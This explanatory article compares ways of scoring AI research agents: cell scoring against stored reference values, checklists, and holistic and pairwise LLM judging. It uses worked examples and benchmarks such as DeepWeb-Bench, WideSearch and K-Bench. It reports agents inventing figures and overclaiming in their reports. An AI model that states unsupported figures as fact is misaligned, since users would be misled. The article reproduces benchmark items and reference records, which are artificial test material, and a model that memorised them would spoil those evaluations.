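# Scoring agent research cell by cell against reference values, compared with holistic scoring of long reports

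## What is being scored, and the two ways to score it

A research agent is an AI system that searches, reads sources and writes up an answer over many steps. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under the name "Deep Research", and people use them for market comparisons, legal briefings, reviews of medical evidence and other work that would take an expert considerable effort. To find out which agents do this well, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers.

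Scoring a coding agent is comparatively simple, because its code either passes a set of tests or fails them. Research reports are harder to score, partly because they are long. The reports in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) averaged 7,100 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), or roughly 5,000 English words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 640 Chinese and English reports averaging about 10,100 tokens. Many different reports can also answer the same question well. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two experts who take up the same query will write different reports, perhaps of equal quality.

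The facts change as well. A model answer on TikTok's legal status in the United States written in January 2025 would not include the joint venture that its owner, ByteDance, agreed to in mid-December of that year. Reports with different purposes also need different standards. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the examples of a market scan and a due-diligence report for an acquisition, and notes that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

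Benchmark designers have responded in two main ways. Some split the answer into small parts and score each part against a stored value under a written rule, while others have a judge read the whole report and give one verdict. Checklists fall somewhere between the two.

### One task, scored four ways

Suppose an investor asks for a comparison of four battery makers on revenue, gross margin and order backlog (orders received but not yet filled), with a recommendation of one firm to invest in. The firms and their figures are invented. The correct table has twelve cells, a cell being one separately scored part of a structured answer:

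| Firm | Revenue, 2025 | Gross margin | Order backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | €2.1bn | 18% | €1.6bn |
| Birch | €3.4bn | 15% | €2.0bn |
| Cedar | €1.2bn | 21% | €0.5bn |
| Dorn | €0.9bn | 16% | not available |

Agent A gets ten of the twelve entries right. It wrongly puts Cedar's margin at 24%, and it makes up a backlog of €2.4bn for Dorn, which does not publish one. It then recommends Dorn because of that backlog. Agent B looks up revenue for 2024 instead of 2025, so its four revenue figures are all more than 10% too low. Its other eight entries are right, including "not available" for Dorn's backlog. Agent B recommends Alder, which has the second-best margin and the second-largest backlog, and warns that Dorn's backlog is unknown.

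In cell scoring, a grader compares each cell with a stored answer, called the reference value. The entries in the table above are the reference values here. A written rule sets the tolerance, which is how far an answer can be from the reference value and still earn full credit. For example, the tolerance might be 2% for euro amounts and one percentage point for margins, with half credit for answers within five times the tolerance and no credit for giving a number where the reference value is "not available". Under these rules, A earns 10.5 out of 12 (87.5%) and B earns 8 out of 12 (67%).

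The twelve marks show where each agent went wrong. But the cells count equally, so A loses one twelfth of the total for inventing a backlog on which its whole recommendation depends, while B loses four twelfths for a single mistake about the year. The recommendation itself has no cell. One could add a thirteenth, but its reference value is not obvious, because a cautious investor and a bold one might reasonably choose different firms.

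A checklist is one kind of rubric, a written set of rules for awarding credit. It consists of criteria, single requirements that a judge marks separately as met or unmet. One for this task might run as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 2025 revenue for all four firms | 4 | met | unmet |
| Gives all four margins to within one point | 4 | unmet | met |
| Notes that Dorn does not publish its backlog | 3 | unmet | met |
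| Recommends one firm | 2 | met | met |
| Argues for the recommendation from the figures | 4 | met | met |
| Cites a company filing for every figure | 3 | unmet | met |
| States an unsupported figure as fact | −6 | met | unmet |

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses this form on a larger scale, with 100 tasks and about 39 criteria per task. Perplexity drew the tasks from real requests to its own agent. Roughly half of the criteria concern factual accuracy. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria, divided by the sum of all the positive weights, and limited to between 0 and 100%. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the heaviest, −500, is for dangerous medical recommendations. By the same formula, A gets 4 out of 20, or 20%, and B gets 16 out of 20, or 80%.

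The checklist puts B ahead of A, reversing the order from the cell scores. B's wrong year counts against it once instead of four times, while A's invented backlog counts against it three times, as a missing disclosure, a missing citation and an unsupported figure. A different author could have written a list that put A ahead. The checklist covers argument and sourcing, which the cells left out, but it loses the cells' partial credit (A gets nothing for three correct margins out of four) and misses anything its author did not think of. A also gets full marks for arguing from the figures, even though the figure it used is invented.

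The other two forms are holistic judgement, in which a judge gives one overall verdict on a whole output. A judge might read A's report and give it 5 out of 10, then give B's report 7. The judge can notice that A's conclusion depends on an invented number, mark A down as heavily as that deserves, and weigh everything else, including the clarity of the prose and the warning about Dorn. But the score doesn't include the reason for it. A judge who never checked Dorn's backlog and simply disliked A's style could have given the same 5. Two judges may also mean different things by a 5.

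Comparative judgement avoids the problem of the scale. The judge sees both reports and picks the better one, here B's, without having to decide what a 7 is. But the choice doesn't show whether B's report is excellent or only less bad than the other, or how much better it is. Chen and colleagues call scoring a single output pointwise, choosing between two pairwise, and ranking several listwise.

A pairwise choice without ties has two possible results, and a whole-number score from 0 to 10 has eleven. Twelve cells, each with three levels of credit, have 3¹², or 531,441. Averaging the cells into one percentage discards most of that detail, so readers benefit from it only if the benchmark's makers publish the individual marks.

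### Three design choices that people confuse

Designing a scoring method involves three decisions: how finely to divide the answer, whether to store a reference, and whether code, a person or an LLM judge (a language model used to score outputs) applies the rule. A designer can make these decisions more or less independently, so cell scoring isn't necessarily objective and automatic, and holistic judgement isn't necessarily subjective.

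A judge can compare a report with a stored reference, such as an expert's report, and still give one overall score. A finely divided rubric can also work without stored answers. Chen and colleagues tested LLM judges on long outputs with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's answer, with both, and with neither. In the battery checklist, a judge needs the true figures to check the revenue criterion but not to check whether the agent recommended one firm. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, sends each criterion to the LLM judge in a separate call and supplies no reference unless the user adds one.

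Anthropic's engineers recommend exact matching by code for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle. "€2.1bn" and "2,104 million euros" are both acceptable entries for Alder's revenue, but a program that compares strings of characters will reject one of them. If the agent writes in paragraphs, the grader must also find the figure, work out which year it belongs to, and decide how to score "just over two billion". A person or an LLM judge can do this, but only by exercising judgement. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores every cell against a stored reference, but still uses a language model, GPT-5.5, as the grader. Cell scoring therefore leaves the grader less to judge, but doesn't necessarily remove the need for judgement.

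Peng and colleagues tested how often LLM judges get such narrow questions wrong by putting 1,615 of them to 18 models. Each question paired one research report with one criterion, and human annotators had already decided whether the report met it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so random guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, and most of the others fell between 88% and 92%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels, about the same as the best model.

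These results are for well-made criteria, though. Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. A benchmark that keeps such criteria would presumably produce more errors.

### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

A scoring method is reliable if the same output gets the same score each time, and valid if the score tracks quality. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, a grader who gave every report 7 out of 10 would be perfectly reliable, but the scores would not distinguish good reports from bad ones.

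Reliability can mean that the same person assesses the same cases consistently, or that different people agree on them. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) makes this distinction for doctors who read test results. For an LLM judge, the equivalent checks are running the same model again and swapping in another model. In *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically generated rubrics, GPT-5 mini judged the same criteria eight times, and its judgements agreed on 97.2% of them.

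An experiment by Ben Avraham and colleagues shows how a steady score can fail on validity. For 20 questions with fast-changing answers, they generated one set of reports from information current as of December 2025, and another as if the agent's knowledge had stopped in January 2025. They then scored both sets with the LLM judge from DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark. For comprehensiveness, the current reports got 50.02 and the outdated ones 50.04. One criterion for a question about TikTok was whether the report gave the deadline for ByteDance to sell, and an expired deadline can satisfy that as well as a current one. When they scored the reports against a checklist of up-to-date facts, which their own agent compiled by searching the web, the current reports got 79.35 and the outdated ones 44.80. That gap was expected, given how they made the checklist. The near-identical comprehensiveness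 scores are more informative, because here a method that scores by separate criteria missed a fault that an informed reader would have caught.

Percentages of agreement, like the 97.2% above, flatter the graders, because two people who mark "met" or "unmet" at random will still agree some of the time. If each tosses a fair coin, they agree on half the criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

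Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 90% of criteria and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find it more intuitive to think about disagreement. At a kappa of 0.8, the judges disagree one fifth as often as they would by chance.

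The worked case is close to a real one. When Peng and colleagues had two groups of annotators label their whole benchmark independently, the groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. Rao and Callison-Burch found lower agreement between two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On 931 criteria, applied to reports from three research agents, the judges agreed 78.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53.

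Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each verdict, so the estimate is not always near 50%. If both judges mark nine criteria in ten as met, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and the same 90% observed agreement now yields a kappa of just 0.44. High raw agreement on a checklist that most reports pass is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. Kappa between two judges is also no evidence of validity, because judges who both overlook Dorn's invented backlog still agree with each other.

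Educational testing has long distinguished analytic marking, which gives separate marks to separate parts or qualities of the work, from holistic marking, which gives one mark to the whole. A century of evidence also shows that teachers' marks vary. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes a 1912 study in which 142 teachers marked the same two English papers out of 100. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Another study it describes, from 1930, had 61 teachers mark the same work twice, eleven weeks apart. On most of the assignments, only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times.

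Jönsson and Balan then ran their own experiment with 24 teachers, who graded four pupils' written English on a six-step scale. Thirteen teachers graded each assignment as it came in and used those grades to decide a final one. The other eleven received all the work together and gave only a final grade. Agreement on the final grade was 66% in the analytic group and 46% in the holistic group, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.41, and the teachers' written justifications were much the same in both. Jönsson and Balan had thought the analytic approach might be less valid, because each decision rests on less of the pupil's work. The sample was small. The experiment also split the grading by assignment and used no answer key, so the result applies to splitting up a judgement but not to using reference values.

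## Scoring each cell against a stored reference value

DeepWeb-Bench, which Xie and colleagues published in May 2026, is a detailed example of cell scoring. Each of its 100 tasks names eight entities, usually companies in the same industry, and asks the same eight questions about each one. A full answer is a table of 64 cells, and the whole benchmark has 6,400 cells. One task covers suppliers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm, and another covers eight Chinese makers of electric cars.

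Every task has the same mix of questions. One asks for a figure that companies tend to publish, such as the number of cars delivered in a year. Four need a calculation from several figures, and two need reasoning about a scenario, such as what a tax change would do to earnings per share. The last tests whether the agent acknowledges when evidence is missing or contradictory, as it is for many of the companies. Xie and colleagues call this calibration.

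An agent has 30 minutes and 200 tool calls (searches and page visits) per task, and it never sees the reference values. It fills in a form for each cell instead of writing a report. The form has fields for the value, the unit, the ends of a range, the derivation and the source URLs, and the agent labels each answer as a precise value, a range or "not available".

### A reference record, field by field

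Every cell has a reference record containing the reference value, its derivation, its sources and its scoring rule. One published record covers the share of operating profit (strictly, earnings before interest and tax, or EBIT) that the Chinese car maker BYD had at risk from the European Union's anti-subsidy tariff, which took effect in October 2024.

| Field | Entry in the BYD record |
|---|---|
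| Answer type | Range |
| Value | About 7%, with a range of 6% to 9% |
| Unit | Ratio (share of the group's EBIT) |
| Derivation | 45,000 cars × 250,000 yuan = 11.25bn yuan of EU revenue; × 17.0% tariff = 1.91bn; ÷ 26bn of group EBIT = 7.3% |
| Sources, with grades | BYD's annual report (T1); the European Commission's tariff regulation (T1); a market report from S&P Global Mobility (T2); a Reuters article (T3) |
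| Source agreement | Consistent |
| Scoring rule | The range rule, with a tolerance of two percentage points on the central estimate; full credit only if the answer's derivation mentions the tariff rate |

Sources are graded from T1 to T4 by who published the number, not by whether it is right. T1 covers company filings, regulators' publications and other official disclosures. T2 covers formal statistical datasets and research firms that publish their methods, T3 covers the established press and analysts at major banks, and T4 covers blogs, forums and other informal sources. Each source entry also has a verdict (yes, partial, no or unverifiable) on whether the page, once opened, supports the figure. Across the benchmark, 61% of the source entries are T1 and 24% are T2.

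Each record labels source agreement as "consistent", "divergent" or "single", where "single" means the figure has only one public source. If the sources diverge, the record also gives the cause, and the reference value is either a range or a figure with a note that reconciles the sources.

Only the answer type, value, unit and scoring rule determine the score. The other fields let someone who doubts the reference value retrace it, but in this case only partly. The derivation ends at 7.3% and doesn't explain the 6% to 9% range, whose endpoints determine how much credit an answer gets.

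### The scoring function

The default rule depends on the type of the reference value. An answer that meets neither condition in its row scores 0.

| Reference value | Full credit (1) | Half credit (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | A single number within the tolerance, with the right sign and direction | The right sign and direction but outside the tolerance; or within twice the tolerance, without a derivation |
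| Range | A range that covers at least 80% of the reference range, with a method | A range that covers 30% to 80% of it; or no method |
| Not available | "Not available", with a one-sentence reason | A wide range that brackets the plausible values, with its method |

The default tolerance is 10% of the reference value for ratios and sums of money, and two percentage points for percentages. "Direction" matters for questions about change, such as whether the average price of a car rose or fell. A cell can also have its own rule, which Xie and colleagues call an override. For example, if a question asks for a revenue breakdown, the parts must add up to within two percentage points of 100%.

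For a range, the grader needs one quantity:

coverage = length of the overlap between the two ranges / length of the reference range

Suppose an agent puts BYD's exposure at 5% to 8% and explains its method. The reference range is 6% to 9%, so the answer covers two of its three points, or 67%, and the default rule gives 0.5. A single number counts as a range of zero length, which covers nothing, so an agent that followed the reference derivation exactly and answered "7.3%" would get 0.

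The BYD cell's override changes these results by adding a tolerance of two points around the central estimate of 7%. The size of the change depends on whether one reads the tolerance as replacing the coverage test or applying on top of it. In the table below, every answer includes a method that mentions the tariff rate, and the midpoint of a range counts as its central estimate.

| Answer | Default rule | Tolerance replaces coverage | Both tests apply |
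|---|---|---|---|
| 6% to 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% to 8% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% to 16% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0% to 100% | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |

Xie and colleagues describe overrides as a way to tighten the default rule, which supports applying both tests. But a tolerance of two points either side of 7% allows anything from 5% to 9%, which is wider than the reference range, so it looks more like a concession to agents that give a single number. The tariff requirement is clearer, because an agent that doesn't mention the tariff rate can't get full credit, whatever its figures. The record doesn't include the score for that case, but half credit seems the natural choice.

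The third type of reference value is "not available". It applies to a cell that asks for the gross margin of Qualcomm's AI chip, the Cloud AI 100, in the 2024 financial year. Qualcomm doesn't report the chip separately, no authoritative research firm publishes an estimate, and too few units ship for anyone to infer the margin from supply-chain data. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available" with a reason and scored 1. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% with an estimation method and scored 0.5. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3%, citing a blog post, and scored 0.

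All three models had run similar searches, so their scores differ because of what they did when they found nothing reliable. A model can't score well by abstaining everywhere, because Xie and colleagues cap the number of "not available" cells in each task, and answering "not available" earns nothing where the reference value is a number.

A task score is the mean of its 64 cell scores, so one cell is worth about 1.6 percentage points. The benchmark score is the mean of the task scores. Half of the questions require calculation, so calculation makes up half of the score. The nine models that Xie and colleagues tested averaged 32.8% on the retrieval cells, 26.1% on the calculations, 27.7% on calibration and 26.2% on the scenarios, which gives 27.2% overall. GPT-5.5 came first with 33.4%. Of the 900 attempts at a task, 26 produced no valid response, and the averages leave these out instead of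 counting them as zeros. That could inflate the average of a model that tends to produce no valid response on hard tasks.

### Why not one verdict, or a pass mark?

Xie and colleagues considered two simpler designs, one of which had a strong LLM judge read a long report and give it a single score. They accept that this would be cheap to run and easy to extend to new tasks. They rejected it because earlier studies had found that such scores can vary noticeably between judge models on the same responses, which they thought incompatible with an evaluation that others can audit. In their account, scoring by cell is less flexible but more reproducible, and it makes it practical for people to check a disputed score.

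This argument rests on other researchers' findings about LLM judges in general. Xie and colleagues did not score the same answers both cell by cell and holistically, and their method still uses an LLM judge, GPT-5.5, for every cell.

The alternative was to pass or fail each task as a whole, but the benchmark's designers expected most or all agents to fail every task under that rule, which would leave nothing to compare. The results support this. Claude Opus 4.7's best score on any task was 85.9%, and Kimi K2.6's was 89.8%. A rule that required all 64 cells to be right would therefore have given both models zero on the whole benchmark, even though Opus scored nearly twice as much as Kimi overall.

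Scoring cells separately also shows where a model goes wrong, but not why, so two annotators classified 500 failing cells by hand. Failure to find an available source accounted for only 12% to 14%. Among the four strongest models, the most common fault was a wrong calculation from the right inputs (31%). Among the other five, it was giving a precise figure when the evidence supported only a range or nothing (38%).

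### Where the written rules run out

The coverage formula doesn't penalize wide ranges. Under the default rule, a range of 0% to 100% with any stated method earns full credit because it covers all of BYD's 6% to 9%, while the far more informative 5% to 8% earns half. The override for the BYD cell catches 0% to 100%, because its midpoint is 50%, but not 0% to 16%, whose midpoint is 8%. Read literally, the "or no method" clause in the half-credit condition would give 0.5 to a range that misses the reference range entirely, if the agent states no method. Xie and colleagues presumably meant the clause for ranges that would otherwise earn full credit.

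The rule for precise values is generous in another way. A company's revenue is always positive, so any positive number has the right sign. In the battery example, where Alder's revenue is €2.1bn, an answer of €50bn would score 0.5, which is more than "7.3%" scores in the BYD cell. On this reading, the clause about twice the tolerance makes little sense, since a value just outside the tolerance already gets half credit for having the right sign. The clause looks left over from a stricter rule that gave distant values less credit. Xie and colleagues justify half credit for a cell on BYD's profit per vehicle by its correct "direction and order of magnitude", but the written rule has no condition about order of magnitude.

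The scores also suggest that the grader was stricter than the written rule. The models averaged only 32.8% on the retrieval cells, even though most of these cells are for disclosed quantities, where any positive number should score at least 0.5. Blank answers and cells whose reference value is "not available" could explain part of the difference, but there would have to be many of them.

Xie and colleagues give the grader four possible marks (1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0), but their appendix sets conditions for every mark except 0.25. The default tolerances are also ambiguous. The BYD record gives its unit as a ratio, and a 10% tolerance on a 7% ratio is 0.7 percentage points, but the tolerance for percentages is two points.

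This leaves GPT-5.5 with a fair amount of discretion. It has to decide when to use the 0.25 mark, how an override combines with the default rule, and what counts as a derivation or an adequate reason. For the Qualcomm cell, it must also decide which margins are plausible, because the record contains no interval to compare with. Some of these decisions need a judge, but a short program could compare the numbers and calculate the coverage, because the agent has already put the value, unit and ends of the range in separate fields. When people rescored a sample of cells, they disagreed with GPT-5.5 mostly on the range cells, where the boundary of the tolerance was ambiguous.

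The grader's discretion is large enough to affect the ranking. GPT-5.5 finished first, 1.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Lowering a mark from 0.5 to 0.25 removes a quarter of a cell, so the two would change places if the grader did this to about four more of GPT-5.5's cells in every 64. A grader that applied the same private rule to both models would usually distort the ranking less, but a lenient or harsh reading of that rule won't affect them equally because models make different kinds of mistakes.

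### When the agent must also find the rows

DeepWeb-Bench tells the agent which companies to cover. In many real tasks, finding them is part of the work: an analyst may want every company in a sector above a certain revenue. The grader then has to deal with missing and surplus entries as well as wrong ones. The usual measures are precision, the share of submitted entries that are correct, and recall, the share of reference entries that the agent found. F1 combines them:

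F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies these measures to tables. Its benchmark has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and gives the agent only the column headings. One question asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with each concert's date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table for that question has 533 entries.

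To compare two tables, a program must know which row of one corresponds to which row of the other. Each reference table therefore has a key, one or more columns that identify a row uniquely, and for the concerts this is the date. Scoring proceeds as follows:

1. A program checks that the answer is a single readable table with the right columns. If not, the answer scores zero.
2. An LLM judge matches column headings and keys that differ only in wording.
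3. The program joins the rows that have the same key. Submitted rows without a partner count against precision, and reference rows without one count against recall.
4. Within each pair of rows, a rule specific to the column compares the cells. The program handles exact text, numbers, dates and web addresses, and the judge handles text that can vary, such as the names of cities and venues.

In step 4, the judge marks each cell 0 or 1 under a written criterion, one column at a time. In a published example, it accepts "1mtokens" for "1m" and rejects "128ktokens" for "200k". EvalScope's *wide search*, the documentation of a toolkit that includes the benchmark, warns that scoring by rules alone is impossible because of the matching in step 2. Criteria can be quite specific, as in an EvalScope sample record for a question about universities, which requires an answer to include all the application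 fees if the reference value lists several.

Errors matter more in step 2. A wrong venue makes only one cell incorrect, but if the agent has the wrong date, or the judge fails to match a date in an unfamiliar format, the whole row goes unmatched. Matching the keys can also require outside knowledge. In the example for this step, the judge must recognise that "doubao-1.6" and "Seed-Thinking v1.6" are the same AI model.

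Wong and colleagues calculate F1 for cells, which they call items, and for whole rows, where a row counts only if every cell in it is correct. They also report a success rate, the share of questions with a perfect table. Suppose the investor in the battery example had asked the agent to find the four firms instead of naming them. The agent finds Alder, Birch and Cedar, gets Cedar's margin wrong and misses Dorn. Each row has four cells, including the firm's name, so the agent has submitted 12 cells, 11 of them correct, and the reference table has 16. Item precision is 11/12, item recall is 11/16, and item F1 is 79%. Two of the agent's three rows are correct and the reference has four rows, so row F1 is 57%. The table isn't perfect, so the success rate for this question is zero.

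The choice of unit made a similar difference in practice. The best system by success rate in 2025, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, had an item F1 of 57.3%, a row F1 of 37.8% and a success rate of 5.1%. People working alone on a sample of the questions reached 82.4%, 69.2% and 20% on the same measures. The people got most of the cells right, but the success rates alone would make both them and the agents look very poor at the task.

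The automatic scoring agreed with human experts on at least 97.8% of items with each of four judge models. However, this figure is partly a result of how Wong and colleagues selected the tasks. During construction, they compared automatic and human scores on a sample answer to each question and revised any question where the similarity was below 95%. Scores can also depend on the judge model. Wong and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025 by default, and *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a later study of multi-agent search, used the official code with the same version. According to EvalScope, the WideSearch paper recommends that version for comparable results, but the toolkit lets users choose another.

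The format check excludes some of the systems that people would most like to test. Wong and colleagues planned to include commercial deep research products, but these often returned a long report with several tables, and the scoring needs a single table. The researchers instead tested the companies' ordinary assistants with web browsing.

### Sets of answers

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, drop the columns and score a plain list. Their benchmark has 900 questions, such as which small countries meet given thresholds for population, life expectancy and measles immunisation. Some have a single answer and others a set. If S is the set of answers that the agent submits and G is the reference set, then

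precision = |S ∩ G| / |S| and recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

where the bars count the members of a set and S ∩ G contains the answers in both. An agent that lists the planets of the solar system and adds Pluto has a recall of 8/8 and a precision of 8/9, so its F1 is 94%.

Gupta and colleagues also put each response into one of four categories: fully correct, partially correct, fully incorrect, and correct with extraneous answers. The last category is for agents that hedge. They treat hedging as failure when a question has a single answer, so "Brazil and Italy" as the winner of the 1994 World Cup scores zero, although the F1 formula would give it 67%.

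DeepWeb-Bench's range rule lacks this protection. Coverage is a form of recall, since it measures how much of the reference range the answer includes, and the rule has no counterpart to precision. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, the leading system in the DeepSearchQA results, had an F1 of 81.9%, and 66.1% of its responses were fully correct. On another 10.3% of the questions, it gave every correct answer plus at least one wrong one. A rule based on recall alone would have given those responses full marks.

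The agent can answer in prose, so the LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has more to decide than in WideSearch. It records whether the response contains each reference answer, then lists any surplus answers. Formulas compute the scores from these judgments, and the judge gives no overall score. But it must decide whether two names refer to the same thing, and whether a country the agent mentions in passing is part of its answer or a candidate it ruled out. If the judge counts a ruled-out country as an answer, precision falls even if the agent's list is perfect.

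### Grading by code alone

A benchmark can remove the judge by restricting what the agent may submit. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) does this for research that measures which genes are active in which parts of a tissue. In each of its 24 tasks, an agent receives raw data and a scientific question, and a program compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. The answer consists of terms from a fixed vocabulary and labels such as an order or a direction.

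One task asks which patterns of gene activity characterise the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. The agent receives a list of candidate patterns and must select the right ones and mark each as enriched or depleted. The correct answer includes low oxygen and scarring among the enriched patterns and normal lung-cell development among the depleted ones. The list also contains plausible wrong options, such as patterns associated with metastasis in general. Each attempt passes or fails, and a missing or unreadable answer fails. No system passed more than 8 of its 72 attempts.

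The program always gives the same answer the same score, but writing the tasks required human judgement. Diks and colleagues reproduced each published finding from the data, had other scientists review it, and discarded many candidates that they could not reproduce or express in a stable vocabulary. In a sample of attempts they read, they still found agents that had done most of the analysis correctly but lost credit for using a different name for an accepted term. An LLM judge could have recognised the synonym. They use LLM judges to assess how far an agent got, but keep those marks out of the benchmark score.

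Programs can also give partial credit when the output is a file of data. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) describes another biology benchmark, BixBench3, in which agents regenerate the intermediate files of published studies. It scores lists of identifiers by F1 and columns of numbers by Lin's concordance, which is lower when the submitted numbers are consistently too high or too low, even if they rise and fall with the reference values. To make the files comparable, BixBench3 has to specify the method, so it doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen a suitable one.

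BIABench has 16 tasks in microscope image analysis and leaves the method to the agent. A program compares the agent's files with the original study's results, and a model that can read images separately grades the method and quality control. The program scores outlines of cells or other structures with the Dice score, which is twice the area of the overlap divided by the sum of the submitted and reference areas. An outline that covers the whole image includes every cell but scores poorly because it is so large. The same formula would work for ranges. For BYD's tariff exposure, where the reference range is 3 points wide, 5% to 8% would score 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 67%, and 0% to 100% would score 2 × 3 / (100 + 3), or about 6%.

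## Scoring a free-form report: overall judgements and checklists

Cell scoring needs a reference value for everything it scores, and real requests rarely come with one. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the unchanged opening messages of 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent for scientists. For example, a scientist might attach measurements of gene activity and ask which genes differ between two groups of samples. These requests had no reference answers, so three LLM judges assessed each of the 1,602 results as a whole.

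### From reading to a score

Each judge received the user's request, the agent's final answer, a summary of its tool calls and errors, and access to any files it had produced. Brueckner and colleagues removed the model's name and running costs, which could have identified the company behind it. The judges opened four files on average before scoring. They were instructed to score what the agent had delivered, so a plan for an analysis didn't count as an analysis. Without access to the files, a judge could easily miss the difference, because 48% of the runs produced no files, although some tasks needed only prose.

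The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10, guided by anchors, which are written descriptions of what particular scores mean. For scientific accuracy, the anchors are roughly as follows:

| Score | Scientific accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | Defensible methods throughout, accurate claims, real and relevant citations |
| 8 | Sound, with small imprecisions that leave the conclusions unchanged |
| 5 | Plausible, but with unchecked assumptions or errors that a reviewer would flag |
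| 3 | Serious errors, such as the wrong method or the wrong units |
| 0 | Invented results or citations, or fundamentally wrong |

The most important anchor is 8, which on every dimension means work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Scores of 9 and 10 are for publishable work.

K-Bench is only partly holistic, because its judges score eight broad dimensions, including reasoning, communication and honesty. They also give an overall score, which is not an average of the eight but reflects what the judge thinks mattered most for the task. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's dimension scores average about 4.1, helped by 6.3 for honesty and 5.1 for tool use, but its mean overall score was 2.8. Nearly two thirds of its runs stopped before the work was finished, and the judges apparently didn't let honesty about unfinished work make up for that.

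Each judge leaves a fairly thin explanation, mainly a yes or no on whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up, a confidence level, and a choice from 16 failure tags, such as "shallow analysis" or "fabricated citations". The most common tag was overclaiming, which appeared on 31% of the assessments. A reader learns from the tag what kind of fault the judge found, but not which sentence contains it. The judges also often disagreed about the fault. At least one judge tagged 54% of the runs for overclaiming, but all three tagged only 13%.

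Anchors should give each score a fixed meaning, but here they only partly succeeded. The three judges ranked the nine models almost identically (Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.955), but their average overall scores were 5.4, 6.2 and 6.4. Two of the judges gave two models an average of at least 8, and the third gave no model an average that high. No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge's standard for an 8 is closest to a scientist's.

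### Turning preferences into scores

Comparative judgement avoids the question of what an 8 means, but it produces choices instead of scores. The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to turn many choices into a ranking. It gives each agent *i* a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose judges compare three agents, X, Y and Z, with 30 comparisons for each pair. X beats Y 20 times, Y beats Z 20 times, and X beats Z 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these results exactly:

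- X beats Y: 4 / (4 + 2) = 67%
- Y beats Z: 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%
- X beats Z: 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

Real results rarely fit so neatly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Researchers usually report the logarithms of the strengths, here 1.39, 0.69 and 0. With sᵢ as the logarithm of pᵢ, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The model can rank agents that no judge has compared directly. Even if nobody had compared X with Z, the other two results would have implied that X beats Z 80% of the time. But only the ratios between strengths matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit as well as 4, 2 and 1, and three terrible agents could have the same strengths as three excellent ones. The model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 20 times out of 30, all three get the same strength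 and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

Brueckner and colleagues fitted the model to pairs derived from their 0 to 10 scores, counting the higher score on the same task from the same judge as a win. This removes differences in the judges' overall strictness. GPT-5.6 Sol had a log strength of 1.73 and Claude Opus 5 had 1.31. The difference of 0.42 implies that Sol should win 60% of the time. Sol won 39.0% of its 534 pairs with Opus, lost 21.9%, and tied 39.1%. Its win rate is 64% excluding ties, and 59% if each tie counts as half a win.

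### Comparing every agent with the same opponent

A benchmark can also compare every agent's output with one fixed piece of work. *GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, uses work by human professionals. Its 1,320 tasks come from real jobs, and one asks for a profit-and-loss statement for a concert tour. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks. In the original procedure, experts compared the AI's output with the professional's without knowing which was which. They rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

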